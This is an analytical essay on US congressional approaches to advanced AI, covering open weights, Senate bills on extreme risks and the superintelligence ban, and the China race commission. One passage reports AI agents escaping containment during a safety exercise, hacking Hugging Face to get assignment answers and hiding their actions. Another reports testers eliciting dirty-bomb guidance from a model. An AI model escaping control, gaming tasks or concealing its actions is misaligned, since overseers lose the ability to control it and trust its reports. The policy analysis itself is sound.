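The task force addressed a hard question about advanced AI in its chapter on open and closed systems. When a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see how they use it or cut off their access.

The members found that published weights encourage innovation and research. A university laboratory can study a model it could never afford to train, and according to the chapter on small business, open models can offset some of small AI firms' large start-up costs. But the members also listed risks: misuse by malicious actors, faster AI development by adversaries, and worse versions of existing harms, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Kudrin and colleagues, one of whom works on government policy at Google, report that the task force did not conclude that restrictions on open weights were appropriate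 but left open the possibility of restrictions later. Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress approved of the call for evidence in judging the risks of open models, though she was much less happy with Congress's overall record on AI.

The report's principles help to explain the result. Child sexual abuse material is illegal however it is made, so prosecutors can already charge the people who create and share it, though AI may greatly increase the amount. Help with making a biological weapon is closer to a new problem. The case for restricting a model on those grounds depends on how much it adds to what a determined person could already learn from textbooks and search engines. If it adds very little, a ban on publishing the weights would greatly hinder researchers and protect almost nobody. Someone who could not show in 2024 that open models added much would have had good reason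 not to restrict them.

This decision can't easily be made in small steps. Congress could restrict open weights after the first serious attack, but the restriction would affect only later models. Mowshowitz's point that nobody can recall published weights applies more strongly here than to the Senate roadmap, because the task force relies on correcting mistakes as they appear. A ban would also do lasting harm. Small firms might never start, and developers abroad could keep publishing models that American law does not reach. A sensible compromise would be to leave most open models alone and test the most capable ones for a few severe dangers before anyone publishes the weights. Testing before release would fit the task force's preference for evidence.

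### The case for the House approach

The best argument for the task force's method is that Congress can act without first settling what AGI is. If an AI system gives patients dangerous advice, regulators need to know what it advises and whether people follow it, not whether the system has reached human level. The Food and Drug Administration can start finding that out with its existing powers, while a new AI agency would spend years hiring staff and arguing over its jurisdiction.

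Delay and overregulation can also hurt people. Chilson pointed out that AI may reduce existing harms such as deadly errors in medical diagnosis, so a rule that keeps a good diagnostic tool off the market harms patients, even if they can't be identified. The task force found that federal compliance requirements are likely to burden small businesses most. Strict licensing might therefore leave advanced AI to the few companies rich enough to build AGI.

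Narrow proposals are also easier for a politically diverse group to support, and Lieu said that the task force's members represented a "wide spectrum of political views". Laws that both parties have backed are more likely to survive the next election.

The two co-chairs seem to have reached this position from different views of extreme risks. Obernolte has often told audiences that the biggest danger from AI is not an army of evil robots taking over the world, and has pointed to nearer problems such as the loss of privacy. In May 2023, however, Lieu signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month earlier, he had joined Senator Edward Markey and others in proposing a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human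 control.

In these remarks, neither man predicts when AGI might arrive. Lieu's nuclear bill shows that someone worried about extinction can also favour small steps. It dealt with one catastrophic danger in one field without having to define AGI. This method is harder to apply to dangers that nobody has yet described so precisely.

### "AI doom" and harm after the fact

Chilson praised the task force for "rejecting alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios" and for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative risks. The second point has some support in the report. In the chapter on AI-generated and altered media, according to Kudrin and colleagues, the members urged policymakers to focus on demonstrable rather than speculative harms. But there was already plenty of evidence that fake images cause harm, and the same advice does not necessarily suit a danger that could be irreversible the first time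 it occurs.

Chilson's word "rejecting" may also be too strong. To reject a scenario, the members would have had to consider it and explain why they found it unconvincing. Leaving AGI out of a glossary and a list of future topics doesn't show that they did, and it is compatible with several views of the risk, including Lieu's.

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which advocates for children's online safety, objected to the same features that Chilson liked. She called the "ex-post, sector-based approach", in which regulators mostly act after harm has occurred, insufficient for AI safety. She wanted Congress to require basic guardrails, transparency and "safety-by-design" early in a product's development. She compared AI to social media, which lawmakers left largely alone for some 20 years and which she blamed for continuing harms. She agreed that no single law could cover every consequence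 of AI, but thought that waiting would leave users unprotected.

Fazlullah's main concern was misuse of ordinary AI products, especially where children are involved, and she did not raise AGI. Yet her argument is stronger for extreme risks than for the ones she had in mind. Congress can still pass laws on social media after two decades of delay, although it can't undo what happened to the first generation of users. It could correct far less after a pandemic started with AI's help. But critics can imagine any number of disasters, and Congress can't legislate against them all, so any rule that applies before harm occurs needs some evidence to trigger it, such as a model's results on a test of biological knowledge.

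Others disputed which dangers count as speculative. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, wrote that the lack of data privacy was the real "x-risk", short for existential risk. She had in mind mass manipulation of public opinion and the spread of facial recognition. The term usually has a much narrower meaning, human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, and Congress could pass an excellent privacy law without reducing that risk.

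Unlike Fazlullah, Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy called the report a "critical step forward" in congressional oversight, even though his group wanted firm requirements for the most advanced systems and the report offered mainly standards, evaluations and research. He agreed with the task force that "a thoughtful, risk-based approach" could promote innovation, but went further than its members by describing robust safety measures as "essential catalysts for sustainable progress". The report's admission that some AI risks are truly new was probably its most useful sentence for his group, which expected to keep lobbying Congress, because it gave supporters of stronger laws a point that members of both parties had already accepted.

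## The case for laws aimed at extreme risks

Two days after the House task force recommended small steps, five senators introduced a bill that would have let the Commerce Department block the release of a dangerous AI model. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, sponsored it with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. They belonged to a loose bipartisan group that wants binding rules on advanced AI before it does serious harm. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had called for licences in 2023. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence.

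### Why they did not want to wait

In April 2024, a month before the Senate roadmap, Romney, Reed, Moran and King described the danger in a letter to Schumer's working group (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). They quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told a Senate committee that "a small group working in secret" with powerful enough AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. If that threat were a contagious disease, punishing the developer afterwards would not stop it spreading.

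The senators admitted that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried about a single tool that would gather it for people with no expertise. In one study they cited, testers got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb. Its first answers repeated public information, but further questions produced more precise estimates. These results don't show whether a novice could build the weapon, and the senators said only that AI "could one day" help.

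The argument also rests on how slowly Congress acts. "We can't wait to act," Senator Jack Reed said in his office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The Future of Life Institute likewise worried that the Senate roadmap's reliance on committees would be too slow. Blumenthal's experience supports this concern. In September 2023 he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but he and Hawley did not introduce their testing bill until September 2025, after developers had released several more generations of models.

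A president can act faster than Congress, but the next president can reverse those actions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The four senators had asked Congress for a permanent framework.

By 2026 supporters of binding rules could also cite real incidents. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage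 agents could do to computer systems, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

### Five proposals in three years

In the table, "operations" are the units of training compute.

| Proposal | Main risks named | AGI or superintelligence | Trigger | Enforcer | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Deepfakes, election interference, breaches of privacy and civil rights, transfers to adversaries | Neither | Sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or high-risk uses | New independent body, perhaps with state attorneys general | Legal liability; no amount given | Framework only |
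| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, April 2024 | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Neither | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus general abilities or a design for a dangerous field | Undecided; four options | None given | Led to the December 2024 bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616), December 2024 | The same four, plus radiological threats | Neither | As in April, if people in the US can use the model | New office in the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Lapsed in January 2025 |
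| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), September 2025 | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation, damage to infrastructure, civil liberties and labour markets | Superintelligence | More than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Loss of human control, disempowerment of humanity | Superintelligence | Superintelligence for the ban; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced |

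None of the five makes AGI a trigger by name. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill comes close in its opening, which describes AI advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, so their ban would also cover much of what others call AGI.

### From a licence to a power to block

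Blumenthal and Hawley's first proposal was broad. Its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). A company that developed a model like GPT-4 would need to register with an independent body and get a licence. To qualify, it would have to manage risks, test the model before release, control its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not claim protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. The law firm Crowell warned in its summary, *Oversight of AI*, of a possible "spate" of lawsuits.

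Most of the harms the pair named were already happening, but licensing and advance testing are also the usual tools against extreme risks. Romney's group adopted both seven months later, but for far fewer companies. Its two-page plan, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The senators said no such models existed yet, so a developer could support the plan in April 2024 without changing any product it sold.

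The senators left the choice of overseer open. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee of several agencies, and wanted scientists and weapons experts on the overseer's staff.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), introduced in the U.S. Senate in December, would give oversight to a new office in the Commerce Department and drop the earlier idea of a licence. The office would design a test, and each developer would run it and send in the results. The office would compare them with how well a person could create the same threat without the model. It could then open a review, finish it within 90 days and prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk. A developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

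This is weaker than a licence, because the December bill would have let a company release its model unless the government objected, rather than making it wait for approval. The bill did not expressly require developers to wait for the 90-day review, although it let the Secretary set timelines by regulation. An understaffed office could therefore miss a dangerous model. The bill authorised $50 million for the office, without specifying yearly amounts.

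Both texts have a larger gap. The office could require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a model that resisted shutdown but refused to help with weapons would pass. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears human extinction from AI, had pointed this out in May in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The institute praised the senators but wanted them to cover AI systems that people cannot control, which could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. The December bill did not adopt this suggestion and only required the office to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress, with the first study due within three years.

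The Senate had about two weeks to consider the bill before it lapsed with the 118th Congress, and Romney retired at the same time.

### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate, covers loss of control and "scheming", meaning that an AI system deceives the people in charge of it. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, some of it classified. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who refused could not release a covered model and would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

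However, the department could not block a model for failing its tests, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a model that had failed all of them. The sponsors wanted evidence first, and the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards and licences. The plan would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The two senators' framework from 2023, two years earlier, had not mentioned superintelligence.

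Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, noted that the bill gave the department no formal power to regulate and no new money, but called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalty for withholding information. That is fair, since a company forced to give the government its most valuable trade secrets would be unlikely to see the programme as voluntary. The programme would still be mild regulation compared with a licensing requirement.

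### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and published it on September 23. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill also includes prison terms, which the sponsors compared with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

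The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would start at once, cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, and end when the department had its full staff and clear rules. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the earlier bills. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

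Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also takes the danger seriously and gave the sponsors credit, but he preferred "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

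### One developer under two proposals

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on rented computers. Under the April 2024 framework, the firm renting out the computers would check the company's identity and report the deal. The developer would notify the overseer before training began, and during development it would build in safeguards against the four kinds of weapon and protect the model from theft.

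Before release, the overseer would evaluate only those safeguards. If the risk was low, the company might get a licence to publish the weights for anyone to download. If it was higher, the licence might allow only limited public use or sales to vetted customers. The senators did not say what would happen if the overseer found the risk too high for any licence, or describe any checks after release.

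Under the 2026 ban, the same company would have to stop as soon as the bill became law. The pause has no end date and depends on a department that doesn't exist yet, so the company could not know how long it would last. Romney's bill gave Commerce 180 days to open a much smaller office and a year to issue regulations, so a wait of well over a year seems likely. The company would then need a charter from the department. It would submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public.

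The department would also look for "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with these traits, but according to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Depending on which account is right, the company might have to abandon its model or only repair it. If the model matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, it would be illegal regardless of its safeguards. The agency would supervise its destruction, and the people responsible could go to prison.

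A smaller company planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have had no duties under the 2024 framework, but the ban would pause its work too.

Romney's group expected companies to keep building stronger models and tried to stop terrorists and hostile states from getting them. Sanders and Casar want to stop anyone, including a careful American company, from building one kind of model. The two proposals have different sponsors, so they show that the range of ideas in Congress has widened, but they aren't evidence that anyone in Romney's group changed their mind.

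### Would the rules help China?

Opponents argue that restrictions would slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Romney's group tried to answer this objection in advance. They limited their rules to the largest models and wrote into the December bill that the American industry should "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". The bill also covered any large model available to users in the United States, so a Chinese company selling there would face the same test as an American one. Officials would still struggle to stop people from downloading a model published abroad. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from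 China and Russia.

A 90-day review would have cost a leading company at most three months of sales per model, unless the office found a problem. The bill's definition of "deploy" would have let the company keep using the model internally during the review, including for its own AI research, so the rules would have done little to slow the development of the next model. But the rules also would not have covered accidents before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Extending them to internal use would cover such accidents but strengthen the objection about China.

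This objection applies much more strongly to the ban because the pause would begin in the United States before any other country had agreed to one. Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping, and the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office's announcement of an earlier bill, Sanders cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down. Both had made this conditional on others slowing down too, so their remarks support a treaty better than a pause by one country.

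Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. He said that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", and complained elsewhere that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", as Common Dreams reported. These are good arguments against self-regulation, but they don't address what China would do during the pause. Sanders's fear that superintelligence "could act independently of human control" is a better reply, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system nobody can control. But if someone can control it, a country that stopped alone might give up a decisive advantage. The disagreement about China is therefore partly about whether control is possible.

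### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Rules can also help the companies they are meant to restrain. The House task force had already found that compliance costs burden small businesses most. Regulators may grow close to the companies they supervise, especially if they hope to work there later.

Blumenthal and Hawley dealt with the second problem by proposing strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Romney's group wrote in both their letter and the bill that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". The bill's clause only states Congress's opinion, so a small company could not enforce it. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations offers more protection, because a company that can afford such a training run can probably afford a safety test.

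The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies reach the same threshold. Romney's bill required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Requiring a vote guards against an agency expanding its own powers, but it brings back the delay the sponsors complain about.

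Romney's group set a maximum fine of $1 million a day, while Hawley and Blumenthal made that amount the minimum. A year of fines at that rate would total $365 million, which a giant technology company could pay but a start-up could not. A fine based on revenue would deter large companies more and be less likely to bankrupt small ones.

The ban could either weaken or protect the leading companies' position. It would stop them from training stronger models, giving smaller companies a chance to catch up, but only as far as the limit of 10²⁵ operations. In their summary, Sanders and Casar discuss pausing development but do not mention models already on sale. If those models stayed on the market, their makers would face no new competitors at the top until the pause ended.

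### The push for a vote in 2026

In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly of existential risks, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill. Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which ran past the November election, and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "HOAX". Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley promised another bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described that stance as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House.

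Some of the more cautious members had also begun to back legislation. Both leaders of the House task force were promoting bills. Ted Lieu's would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Jay Obernolte's Frontier Act was a comprehensive regulation bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on "catastrophic" risks.

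The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which could divide the supporters of federal rules. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits, including checks before companies use models internally. They also asked that states remain free to go further, and warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

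## The case for treating AGI as a race with China

Senators who want binding rules have to explain why those rules would not give China the lead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission started from competition with China. The top recommendation of the 32 in its November 2024 annual report was a Manhattan Project-style plan to race to AGI and acquire it, according to MeriTalk. The Senate roadmap had asked for closer monitoring of rivals and a study of AGI before any policy, but the commission defined AGI in one sentence and then turned directly to contracts and supplies.

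### What the commission asked for

Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government can't be sure of funding after the first year. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which moves government orders ahead of other customers'. For example, a factory that had already promised a transformer to a city's power company would have to fill a DX-rated order from an AGI data centre first if it couldn't deliver both on time. The commission did not list the items that would qualify. Advanced chips surely would, and generators and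 cooling equipment might.

The recommendation has no budget, deadline or lead agency, and it sets no conditions on safety or on protecting the finished system from theft. It also lacks a clear end point. The Manhattan Project's leaders knew they had succeeded when a bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. Officials running an AGI programme would find success harder to recognise, because the commission's definition blurs AGI with superintelligence.

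### The evidence behind the recommendation

The recommendation comes at the start of a chapter on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. In the part on AI, the commission compared the two countries' strengths, mostly with figures from 2022 to 2024.

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Dominated design; relied on Taiwan for manufacturing | About five years behind the leaders in mass production of the best logic chips |
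| Cloud computing | Three largest companies had 67% of the world market | Three largest companies had about 8% |
| AI models | In the lead | At least one or two years behind, by estimates from early 2024; close to GPT-4 on some measures by June |
| Data | Better quality and diversity | More data on users' behaviour and from public surveillance |
| Top 2% of AI researchers | 57% worked there in 2022, down from 65% in 2019 | 12%, up from less than 3% |

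The commissioners had good reason to expect strong competition from China, which was behind in most of these areas but gaining in some. Its state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had published a plan to make the country a leader in AI by 2030.

Competition in AI is much broader than a race to AGI, however, and the commission did not mention AGI in its discussion of China's AI. Its military evidence concerned nearer-term uses. Researchers had found 119 AI contracts among almost 2,000 that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. Of the AI contracts, the largest group, 38%, was for autonomous vehicles, and the next largest was for intelligence and surveillance.

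The commission drew on its February 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*. In its pages on AI, it cited Ngor Luong of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on Chinese investment, and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation on AI in online influence campaigns. Both subjects matter to national security, but Congress can't learn from either whether AGI is near or whether Beijing is trying to build it.

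Critics also found basic mistakes. The commission wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company. These errors don't affect the figures on chips or researchers, but they suggest that nobody familiar with the products checked the pages closely. That is worrying in a document whose first recommendation is a national AI programme.

### The commission's later work

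Commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken defended the AGI proposal to Axios (2025) that February, when neither Congress nor the new Trump administration planned much regulation of AI. By November 2026, Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair, but the commission's most prominent requests had changed.

The commission's members reported "broad and bipartisan consensus" on the contents of their *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The large national initiative they recommended this time was for quantum technology, with AI alongside it, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Congress itself took a smaller step on AGI, a steering committee in the Defense Department.

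None of the ten chapters in the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has AGI in its title. One covers how China collects and uses data, and another covers China's attempt to control the "AI stack", from chip manufacturing to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reported that the commission made 30 recommendations, 10 of them priorities, and that AI, chips and data security were the leading subjects.

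The commission still used the term in *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper published in March that repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts. But the paper's main argument is that China could gain from AI even if American export controls kept it from training the most powerful models. Chinese companies release open models that need less computing power to use, factories adopt them, and the factories produce industrial data that foreign rivals can't get. A country that won the race to AGI might therefore still lose much of its manufacturing to one that had put ordinary AI into every factory.

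### The House Select Committee

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In June 2025, he called a hearing on how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes" in AI, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The hearing was titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025).

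Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's top Democrat, said that "China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI" and warned that Chinese AGI would "surveil and suppress us at every turn" (Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*). He concluded that the United States had to build AGI first. His argument assumes that AGI would serve whichever government built it.

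Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, questioned that assumption. She described superintelligence as an existential threat and asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of such a system.

Not all the witnesses treated the contest as a short race. Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, expected the rivalry to shape the global political order for "coming years and decades". If it lasts that long, there is less reason to stake everything on one system. But Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, called the rivalry's scope "uncertain".

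In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz was encouraged by some excellent questions about AGI, but complained that most speakers assumed that winning was what mattered. They often seemed to define winning as market share, "without any actual mechanistic model of any of it". This confuses selling the most chatbots with building the first AGI, and a policy can help with one while harming the other. For example, exporting advanced chips might increase American companies' sales but also help a Chinese laboratory train a stronger model.

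The Select Committee's publications of November 2026 were mainly about that commercial and industrial contest. "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must" accused China of using smuggling and fraud to get advanced chips, and said Beijing wanted "control of the full AI stack" (ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China* (2026)). A later joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

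The chairmen compared the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and removing it later cost billions. Dependence on Chinese suppliers is a serious problem, but it differs from the problem of a Chinese AGI and calls for different remedies. The committees' recommendations included building a competitive American open-weight model.

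### Four claims behind the race

The case for an AGI programme depends on four claims: AGI is possible soon, the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, China is racing to build it, and a government programme would help America win. The commission argued for some of these claims more than others.

#### AGI is possible soon

The commission gave no date or probability for AGI. It cited an estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, but that figure covers AI in general. Supporters can fairly reply that models have improved very quickly since 2024, so the claim is easier to defend now than when the commission made it.

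What Congress should buy depends on how soon AGI will arrive. Priority orders for today's chips might be decisive if AGI is two years away. If it is 20 years away, those chips will be obsolete long before anyone builds it, and money for basic research and training would probably do more good.

#### The first country would stay ahead

According to the commission, a country that leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor", especially where being first brings an advantage. As an example, it described how programmers learn NVIDIA's software because so many companies own its chips, and companies buy more of the chips because so many programmers know the software.

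AGI might make this effect much stronger. A system that did AI research as well as the best scientists could help design its successor, and a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. This is the best argument for racing, though the commission did not make it.

History gives some reason for doubt. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from stolen American secrets. The commission's own chapter gives a more recent example. In 2019 American restrictions cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Android, and many observers expected its phone business to suffer permanently. Five years later, Huawei's own operating system was running on more than 900 million devices.

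Rivals can also copy a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In April 2026 testimony to the Select Committee, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Google's and Anthropic's warnings about the practice. The House committees later concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A government could prevent this by keeping an AGI secret, but it would then have to give up most of the income from selling it. Without secrecy, a lasting lead depends on the system improving faster than others can copy it, and nobody has shown that it would.

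#### China is racing to build AGI

"China is racing towards AGI," Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters when the 2024 report came out. Critics answered that his own commission had published no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, and the chapter contains none. The 2017 plan shows that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but a government can want AI for better factories, drones and medical scanners without trying to build AGI.

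Other evidence in the chapter suggests that China is not in an all-out race. The commission reported that Chinese regulators make companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a chatbot's answers are politically safe. A government that valued speed above everything would be unlikely to impose this requirement. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are also competing in other ways, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

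This does not prove that China has no AGI programme, since a secret one might leave few public traces. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also openly say that AGI is their goal. But a company's ambition is weaker evidence than a state programme with a budget, and Helberg needed evidence of such a programme to support his claim.

Overestimating a rival can lead a government to spend too much. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Better intelligence later showed that the United States was ahead, but by then the fear had helped to justify a large build-up. An American AGI programme named after the Manhattan Project could also persuade Chinese leaders to start racing for AGI, which the commission thought they were already doing.

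#### A government programme would help

ThePrint reported that Helberg saw energy as a major bottleneck for training large models and suggested that faster permits for data centres could be part of a partnership between government and industry. The bottleneck was real, but Congress can speed up permits without creating an AGI programme. A DX rating would mostly decide who gets existing electricity and transformers first. It would not by itself increase the supply, so hospitals or power companies might wait longer.

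Companies already had strong reasons to spend their own money on advanced AI, so public funding might pay for work they would have done anyway. They also had reasons to ask for public funding, and OpenAI had called for more of it a week before the commission's report appeared.

The commission was sceptical of the same approach in China. It quoted research finding that most of Beijing's state-backed investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions" because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. American officials might do better. Large public programmes can work, as the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing did, but both of those had well-defined technical goals, and the commission did not set one for its AGI programme.

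The better argument for government involvement is that officials could require strong protection against theft, outside testing and a plan for keeping control of the system in return for funding, but the commission didn't ask for any of these conditions.

### Speed and safety

The remaining objection is that racing makes AGI more dangerous, whoever wins. Suppose an American laboratory needs four months to test a new system properly. If it believes its nearest rival is a year behind, it has time to run the tests, but if it believes the rival is only a month behind, its managers will be tempted to skip some because finishing them could mean losing the race. Because this pressure depends on what the managers believe, an exaggerated report of Chinese progress could weaken safety even if China were far behind.

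Supporters of racing reasonably reply that only a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing, so a larger American lead would create time for safety work. This argument fails if the leader spends all of that time building an even stronger system. A programme meant to create time for safety work would need a rule about when to stop and test, but the commission asked only for "a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".

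An agreement with China could ease the pressure on both sides, but Beijing's record is mixed. The commission noted that China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. China also refused to support an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. None of the chapter's recommendations would have continued the Geneva talks.

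## Whether the reports favour innovation over protection

Supporters of a race with China treat almost any limit on American AI companies as a disadvantage. In May 2024, many civil rights groups thought the Senate had taken the companies' side. Schumer called the Senate roadmap "balanced" between innovation and risk, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights coalition, found it "scant on details", especially about guardrails.

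### Counting the Senate's recommendations

The senators put "innovation" in the titles of their roadmap and its first chapter. "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" is the seventh of eight chapters. This order is weak evidence of their priorities because the chapters follow the order in which the senators held their forums.

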